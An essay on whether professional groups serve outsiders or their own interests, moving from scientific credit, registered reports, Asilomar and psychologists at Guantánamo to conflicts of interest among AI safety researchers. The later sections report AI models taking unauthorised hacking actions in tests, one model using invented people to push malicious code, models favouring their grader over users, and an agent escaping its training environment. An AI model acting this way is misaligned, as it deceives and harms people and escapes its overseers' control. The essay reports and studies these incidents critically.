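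Merton thought that credit was the only property a scientist has in a discovery, so he considered it normal for scientists to quarrel over who was first. He also noted that scientists can get the recognition they want only by publishing, so their desire for it helps make knowledge public. Two philosophers have since argued that selfish competition for credit can also serve science by spreading researchers across different approaches.

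Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with a possible conflict between what is rational for each scientist and what is best for the community. Scientists who reason well from the same evidence may all choose the most promising method. But the community would often do better if some tried another method, in case the most promising one fails.

Suppose twelve scientists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 0.8 chance of working and another, independently, has a 0.4 chance. If all twelve choose the better method, the chance of success is 0.8.

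Now suppose that each method, if it works, pays a prize of 1 that everyone who used it shares equally. With all twelve on the better method, each can expect 0.8 ÷ 12, or about 0.07. Someone who moves to the other method has no one to share with and can expect 0.4, so scientists will keep moving until nobody gains by it. This happens when eight use the better method and four use the other:

- Each of the eight expects 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.10, and would get 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08 by moving.
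- Each of the four expects 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.10, and would get 0.8 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.09 by moving.

The better method has a 0.2 chance of failing and the other has a 0.6 chance, so the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance that at least one works has therefore risen from 0.8 to 0.88. The scientists care only about credit, but they find the structure more often than they would if each had chosen the method most likely to work.

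Real scientists usually compete under a harsher rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and almost none to a rival who was a week behind. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule, though it looks unfair, helps to distribute researchers among competing programmes in a way that benefits society. A second discovery of the same fact adds little to what the public already has, so rewarding only the first gives scientists a reason to avoid a race that someone else will probably win.

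The example is a small version of Madison's argument that rivalry can serve the public, and it has similar limits. Credit doesn't attract scientists to a method that is unlikely to work. If the other method had only a 0.05 chance of working, a scientist who moved to it would lower their expected credit from 0.07 to 0.05, so all twelve would stay put, even though a single volunteer would raise the chance of success to 0.81. Twelve public-spirited scientists who talked to each other could send that volunteer, and in the original case they could divide themselves eight to four without any prize. Credit is useful mainly when scientists are selfish or cannot coordinate.

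Competition also has harms that the example leaves out. Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007), in *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships*, held focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists, who said that competition led to strategic game-playing and less open sharing. Credit also depends on what journals publish. If journals favor exciting results, ambitious scientists have a reason to find them whether or not they are true.

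### Registered reports

Journals have long preferred studies that confirm their hypotheses. A psychologist whose experiment finds nothing may leave it unpublished, or analyse the data in different ways until a positive result appears. Registered reports are meant to remove this temptation. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Psychologists developed this format themselves, starting at a few journals in about 2013, and hundreds of journals now offer it.

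*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, as did 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which may have been doubtful, but even among those that tested something new the figure was only 50%.

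The 96% is too high to be an honest record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, which is better than many studies achieve, only 80% of the results would be positive. The difference must come from results that were never published or that researchers adjusted until they looked positive.

Later work suggests that a journal's promise to publish whatever the result matters more than a plan recorded in advance. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers judge registered reports alongside comparable ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally creative. But when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others in *Preregistration in Practice* (2024), the preregistered studies had just as many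 positive results. These studies had a recorded plan, but most had no guarantee that a journal would publish a disappointing result.

Registered reports are better evidence about the effect of journal rules than about the character of researchers. The psychologists who write them have the same training and ambitions as those who write standard articles, and some have written both. The formats differ in whether the journal decides to publish before or after it sees the results. The comparison is not perfect, since researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose them. But a gap of about fifty percentage points is hard to explain by a difference in honesty between two groups of psychologists.

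Scheel and colleagues' finding supports one part of Niebuhr's thesis, because a profession whose members overwhelmingly endorse honest reporting produced a badly misleading literature. It counts against another part, because members of the same profession noticed the problem, measured it and devised a remedy. The finding does not directly test the thesis, since the study did not compare psychologists in a group with psychologists alone.

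### Durkheim and Smith on occupational groups

Merton thought that honesty would be harder for members of other professions than for scientists. A scientist's work goes mainly to other experts, who can check it, while doctors and lawyers serve clients who know much less than they do and can be easy to exploit. These clients have to rely partly on the profession to police its own members. Social theorists had long asked whether clients should rely on this.

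The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that occupational groups were one of the best hopes for modern morality. He made this case in lectures published as *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals* and in a preface he added to *The Division of Labour in Society* in 1902. Durkheim observed that lawyers, soldiers and priests had well-developed duties, while business people had little more than a vague idea of fair dealing. He attributed the difference to organisation, since lawyers had a professional body whose members met, knew one another and cared about its good name, but a manufacturer and his competitors had no such body. He thought the state was too remote to understand each trade and the family had no part in it, so he concluded that only people who did the same work could write suitable rules and notice when someone broke them.

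Durkheim also believed that people overcome their selfishness by becoming attached to a group. A person who regularly works with others comes to feel part of something larger and becomes willing to make sacrifices for it. Niebuhr agreed that groups produce this willingness, but he would have asked, as he did about patriotism, what the profession used it for. Durkheim acknowledged that the old guilds had ended up defending their privileges, and he wanted the new occupational groups to answer to the state, which could consider everyone else's interests.

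Adam Smith had been much more suspicious. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he wrote that people of the same trade seldom meet, "even for merriment and diversion", without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public" or a scheme to raise prices. He thought a free country could not forbid such meetings, but that the law should not encourage them. He even objected to a public register of everyone in a trade, because it would help people find each other who might otherwise never have met. He also rejected the argument that trades need guilds to keep up standards, because he thought a workman's real discipline came from the fear of losing his customers.

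Smith's remedy works well for bread, since a customer can tell when a loaf is stale, but less well for surgery, where a patient may never learn that the operation was unnecessary. Durkheim's argument is therefore strongest where customers are least able to judge what they are buying, but a conspiracy would also be hardest to detect there.

Many professional rules fit both accounts. An examination that keeps out incompetent doctors protects patients, but it also reduces competition and raises the incomes of those who pass. A rule against criticising a colleague in front of a patient may prevent needless alarm or conceal negligence. To tell whether a profession makes its members more moral or just more organised, one has to find cases in which protecting outsiders would go against the members' own interests.

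### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists faced such a case in the early 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted other scientists and put off the experiment.

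In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including James Watson, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause, although many were unhappy about it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

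The main pause lasted about seven months, and some experiments waited nearly two years. This was a real sacrifice for the scientists concerned, who gave up the most exciting work in their field at a time when the priority rule would have rewarded anyone who cheated. But the sacrifice was limited, because the pause covered only certain experiments and laboratories could continue with others. Everybody also stopped together, so nobody who complied fell behind a rival.

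Berg had already stopped on his own in 1971, so his case doesn't show that the group was better than the individual. Stronger evidence comes from scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated but stopped anyway. At Asilomar, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg both argued against strict rules, Watson having changed his mind since signing the letter. Some of those who complied would presumably have continued if they had decided alone. In their case, the group restrained its members to protect laboratory workers and the public, which Niebuhr's universal claim does not allow for.

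The scientists' own interests also influenced the outcome. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if an accident injured someone, which helped to produce an agreement. Many participants also hoped that writing their own rules would keep Congress from imposing stricter ones. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none became law. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both men had signed Berg's letter. The patents earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million, which is hard to reconcile with Merton's norm of common ownership.

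Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that scientists should not treat Asilomar as a model, because it let experts decide which risks counted before anyone else could speak.

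People who lived near the laboratories had to insist on being heard. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of local residents who were not specialists studied the question. In early 1977 the board decided that the research could go ahead with additional precautions. Its decision is evidence against the fear that outsiders would have banned what they did not understand.

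About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The organisers, who included the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, put biological weapons on the programme and invited many people from outside the laboratory sciences. They admired the earlier scientists' willingness to stop and think, but these choices also amounted to admitting that the 1975 meeting had been too narrow.

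Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that the molecular biologists resumed, and bacteria with recombinant DNA soon produced human insulin for people with diabetes. Both the public and the scientists benefited. But this means that Asilomar was never a hard test of whether a profession would permanently give up valuable work.

### Psychologists and interrogation

The American Psychological Association faced a harder test after the attacks of September 2001, when the US government began to use psychologists in interrogating prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. The Department of Defense was one of the country's largest employers of psychologists. A strict rule would have protected foreign prisoners suspected of terrorism, who were about as far outside the profession as anyone could be.

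In 2005 the association set up a task force on the ethics of this work. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. After meeting for one weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations, and that their presence helped keep these "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". One of the other members, Jean Maria Arrigo, later publicly criticized the process.

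Other professions adopted stricter rules. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association declared that psychiatrists should not take part directly in interrogating prisoners, including by being in the room or suggesting techniques for a particular prisoner. The American Medical Association adopted a similar rule for all doctors a few weeks later. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists to advise interrogators.

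In 2014 the American Psychological Association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate its conduct. His report, published in July 2015, concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce ethical guidelines no stricter than the department's existing ones. Hoffman thought the association's officials mainly wanted to please the department, but also wanted good publicity and to let psychologists expand their work for the military. He found no evidence that they had known about the abusive interrogations at the time, but he thought they had good reason to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out. Some of the psychologists he criticised rejected these findings and sued for defamation.

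If Hoffman was right, an ethics code meant to restrain a profession became a way to win favour with an important client, which is very close to what Smith feared. The officials could have done this without being cruel, thinking of themselves as serving psychology, much as Niebuhr's patriots serve their country and the Mennonite officials served their church.

The case also allows a rough comparison between the group and its members. In 2007 the association's governing council rejected a proposal to keep psychologists out of such interrogations. A year later, critics forced a ballot of the whole membership. Voting privately by post, members chose by 8,792 to 6,157 to bar psychologists from working in places that violated international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for independent human rights groups. According to Hoffman, officials then limited the vote's effect. On this question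 the members, deciding separately, were more considerate of outsiders than the organisation was. But most members did not vote, and those who did may have cared more than the rest.

In August 2015, a month after the report appeared, the council voted by 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The representatives had learned how the earlier policy came about, and by then opposing the ban would have been more embarrassing than supporting it. This is a likelier explanation for the vote than that so many of them had independently changed their minds about prisoners. The profession's norms did work, but only after journalists and dissident members had exposed what its leaders had done.

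Medicine has an old and widely known rule against harming people, which made it easier to agree on a policy. The medical and psychiatric associations also had less to lose by offending the Pentagon, so their policies are not enough to show that doctors are more ethical than psychologists. The associations' statements also did not bind every member. *Ethics Abandoned* (2013), the report of an independent task force, found that both doctors and psychologists had helped with the abuse of prisoners while working for the military and the Central Intelligence Agency.

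By the end of 2015 the military had sharply reduced the role of psychologists at Guantánamo because of the council's vote. The new policy allowed military psychologists there to treat only soldiers, not prisoners. In 2018 some members proposed an exception to let military psychologists treat prisoners. The council rejected it after opponents argued that a prisoner could not trust a psychologist who answered to his captors.

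## Whether AI safety researchers can resist the interests of their own groups

Many AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, are in a similar position to the military psychologists at Guantánamo, since they work for the companies whose products they are supposed to judge. Others work in universities, government institutes and independent organisations, which have interests of their own. The harms that worry these researchers most, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control, would reach far beyond a company's customers, so the outsiders at risk include nearly everyone else.

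### What each group has to lose

Researchers at AI companies often own shares in their employer. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares and finds a flaw in a product. Fixing it would delay the product and lower the share price by 5%, so reporting it would cost her $100,000. She may report it anyway, but she has a reason to hope that the flaw is minor. So do the colleagues who review her work, because they own shares too. As with the water board, adding reviewers with the same interest would not help.

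Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a finding would look, so researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher also said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

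University researchers are freer to say what they think but have much less money. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Many academics also believe they cannot study the most advanced models without joining a company. A professor who hopes to get access to a model or jobs for her students has some reason to stay on good terms with the firms she studies.

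Government institutes don't sell models, but they need companies to give them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, has tested several Anthropic models for signs of misbehaviour, including an early version of one that the company had not yet released. AISI describes this work as part of a collaboration with Anthropic. An institute that publishes a harsh report risks losing early access to the next model.

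Independent organisations depend on a few donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. The founder of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, came from a leading AI company, as did several of its researchers. Around San Francisco, safety researchers at non-profits and at companies are often close friends, former colleagues or couples. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handle these ties in good faith, but a tester who reports that a model is dangerous may be criticising her partner's work.

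The belief that one's own side must stay ahead is the interest closest to Niebuhr's account of patriotism. Suppose that each of four companies puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if it builds the most powerful systems first, and at 20% if a rival does. Each then has a conscientious reason to race, even if the risk would fall to 5% if all four slowed down. At most one of them can be safer than all the others, so at least three are mistaken. A researcher who works nights to keep a careful company ahead is making a real sacrifice for humanity as she sees it, and that may keep her from asking what the company does with its lead.

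### Critics and defenders of the field

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method because they wanted models to do what people intend, but it also made models much more useful. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had only learned to copy good examples.

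Safety researchers also worked on WebGPT, a system that browsed the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT used much of the same code, and its success then drew many billions of dollars into the race these researchers had feared.

The essay also criticizes the "overhang" argument that quick progress now can make later progress slower and safer by using up the easy gains. This works only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits progress later. But people who cared about safety used the argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, while others found reasons to increase the supply of chips and skilled workers. Together they left hardly any limit in place. Each person could believe their own contribution was harmless because they assumed someone else's part of the problem would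 stay hard.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human feedback, disagrees about its importance. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good conversations instead. Nobody can test this, but the essay does not depend on the answer, because its writer does not claim to be certain that faster progress was bad for the world. The main charge is that researchers almost never challenged self-serving arguments made by powerful people in their own field. The best evidence is the writer's own admission. Looking back at an old forum post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, the writer found that they had voted strongly against it, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. One vote proves little, but it is a clear case of someone suppressing a criticism on behalf of the group and later seeing its merit.

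The same essay defends these researchers, saying that they think about their effects on the world "more seriously and earnestly than any other comparably-sized community". This carries some weight because it comes from a severe critic who knows many of them. But it is a judgement about their motives, and Niebuhr never denied that patriots were sincere. Like a church that mistakes its own interests for God's will, a company that believes it is saving humanity may find it harder to admit a commercial motive than one that only wants to sell software.

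Transformer has a different complaint, that the field is too closed. Many researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum with its own history and favourite ideas, and skip academic journals and conferences. One reason they gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Other critics compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers, to studies of apes from fifty years ago. The psychologists who ran those studies hoped that apes could learn language, and they read too much into the apes' behaviour. The critics point out that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon.

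This would bias researchers towards finding danger, whereas shares in an AI company would bias them towards missing it. Opposite biases can correct each other, as rival theories do in science, but they won't correct a belief that both sides share, such as that careful people ought to build powerful AI before careless people do. People usually defend the closed circle on the grounds that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the independent evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

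### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If it could not do so in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text as quoted by PC Gamer. No law required this at the time, so the policy is some evidence of self-criticism.

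In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

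The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), puts the main argument more bluntly: if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

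It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safeguards. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

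Anthropic's promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably both the most dangerous case and the one in which Anthropic would lose most by pausing. For cases like this, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Critics reacted angrily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the pause commitment is gone but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

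Under its old policy, Anthropic took on some expense to protect outsiders. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against people who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and it kept them, but by its own account the cost was reasonable. A pause would have cost far more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. In the new policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen".

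The argument about rivals may still be correct. If a pause would give careless companies the lead, it would not benefit outsiders. But every company can use the same argument, just as Niebuhr's nations said they would disarm if their neighbours did. The people at Anthropic who accepted the argument also had a strong interest in doing so.

So it matters who can check the reasoning. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve each one. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust elects most of the board, and its members may not directly hold shares. At least 200 employees see the full report. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave it to all staff with ordinary clearance, but the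 company narrowed access in July 2026.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of the report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out a good deal, although the trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone who works there. Ordinary friendship does not disqualify them. Anthropic takes the field's personal and financial ties more seriously in these rules than most companies would, but it wrote the rules itself and its board can change them. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February.

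### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit to avoid this sort of pressure. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping the company under non-profit control, quotes Sam Altman, now its chief executive, saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a very high price. Some were loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and nobody can separate these motives from the financial one. The employees defeated the only body that could overrule their leaders for the public's sake.

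Four months before that, OpenAI had created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Keeping the promise would have been a substantial sacrifice, since the company could have used the same chips for products. Outsiders had no way to check whether it did, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that much and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

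In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the reply, in which the company's leaders wrote that there was no proven way to handle the path to very powerful AI and that they took their role seriously. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which had studied whether the company and the world were ready for such systems. In February 2026 it disbanded a small group called Mission Alignment, moved its members to other work and described the change as routine reorganisation.

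When a company closes a safety team, the same people may continue the work elsewhere in the company. But a separate team has a leader who can object and a budget that shows how much the company values the work. Once the members are spread among product groups, each of them reports to a manager who has to meet a launch date.

Leaving was expensive for some of them. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy, refused so that he could speak freely, though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's article, Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and the company released former employees from the promise.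 As with the American psychologists, publicity brought about the change after internal objections had failed.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns in public if internal channels failed. Six of them signed anonymously.

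Others left for less obviously selfless work. Leike went to Anthropic, a direct competitor, to lead a similar team. Sutskever founded an AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the Superalignment team, set up an investment firm, which *What just happened?* criticises for putting $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Miles Brundage, who had led the readiness team, said he wanted to be less biased and freer to publish, and later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

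Kokotajlo's case supports Niebuhr, since one man accepted a loss that his company would not accept and that most of his colleagues avoided. But he also belonged to a movement that took the same dangers seriously and could offer him friends, readers and funding after he left. The close ties that make this field insular also make it easier for a member to resign from a company. This fits Hauerwas's view that a person who defies one community usually has the support of another.

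### Research that exposes a company's own models

In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, some of them attacked real targets. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, and it had not told them to stay offline. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

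AISI disclosed all this in August in its *Incident Report*, although its own testing arrangements had made the attack possible. Anthropic then investigated its model, Mythos 5, and reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic judged the model's conduct severely dishonest.

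AISI published its own investigation on the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

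That advice removes a convenient excuse for Anthropic. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and AISI's investigations also differed on why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have noticed more often that they were being tested. The first explanation would be much better news for Anthropic, which sells the models. Someone who read only one investigation's report might not realise that the question was open.

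Publishing such findings hurts a company's reputation somewhat, but AISI had already made this incident public, so Anthropic could not have hidden it. Three earlier incidents are better evidence. On 30 July 2026, before AISI's report, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that an outside partner had set up wrongly. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added that this search had missed a fourth case. Staff found the missing records only while gathering material to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

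So Anthropic learned more about its own conduct because it expected an outside reader, even before METR had reported anything. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

An episode in September shows how weak an outside tester's position can be. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic for the first time released a model without sending it to AISI. Anthropic had reason to be careful about outside hacking tests after what had happened in one, and it had paused some of them while it tightened its controls. But the evidence that the new model was safer then came from Anthropic, whose own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for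 Mythos 5. Whatever its motives, Anthropic decided whether its most effective critic would see the model before release.

OpenAI has also helped outsiders find fault with its methods. Højmark and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a model may learn to seek high scores instead of helping people. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, then watched which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured.

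This result was unwelcome for OpenAI, which relies on reinforcement learning to improve its products, but its researchers still co-authored the paper. Apollo needed unreleased versions of the model to do the work, and OpenAI chose to provide them. That was a real contribution to the safety of people outside the company, though it would have been much larger if OpenAI had given up a profitable kind of training because of the result.

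Transformer warns that publicity about danger can also be good for business. An AI company that calls its product frighteningly powerful, and itself the responsible firm to build it, attracts customers as well as concern. Disclosure alone is therefore an uncertain sign of unselfishness. A researcher's report on a model that tried to deceive a volunteer programmer is hard to read as advertising, but a report on the same model's skill at hacking could easily be both a warning and an advertisement.

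### Attempts to slow down together

The surest way for AI companies to show concern for outsiders would be to slow down, but they say they cannot do this alone. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government for a way to slow AI development if it became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been. But many of them presumably owned shares that would lose value in a slowdown, and they publicly asked for a restraint that their employers had not adopted. Like the psychologists who voted by post, they seem to have been more cautious as individuals than the organisations they belonged to.

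On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal, asking AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also revealed that an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment, and that OpenAI had responded by pausing work on its strongest models in September. They said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

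If so, it is the best example here of a company accepting a loss that might protect outsiders, and it weakens the claim that no company can risk stopping alone. But it is hard to judge, because OpenAI had its own reasons to repair a system that had let an agent out, and the description of the loss comes from OpenAI itself.

The proposal needs some way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. If the model gives the fragments that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

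loss = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time they began solving open problems in mathematics. This means their perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

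Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and raised two objections. First, each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. A firm with repetitive code would get a lower perplexity from the same model. Second, perplexity covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning afterwards. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues give this fear some support, since they found that reinforcement learning made models more attentive to their grader.

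Anthropic has an obvious interest in rejecting a measure that its main rival designed. But other people can check Kaplan's objection against published scores, and he still offered to work with OpenAI and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Their agreement resembles the prisoner's dilemma with deposits, except that nobody holds the deposits yet. Neither company has so far lost anything by making these proposals.

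An agreement between rivals to hold back a product also looks like a cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to slow down by supporting the idea in public (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

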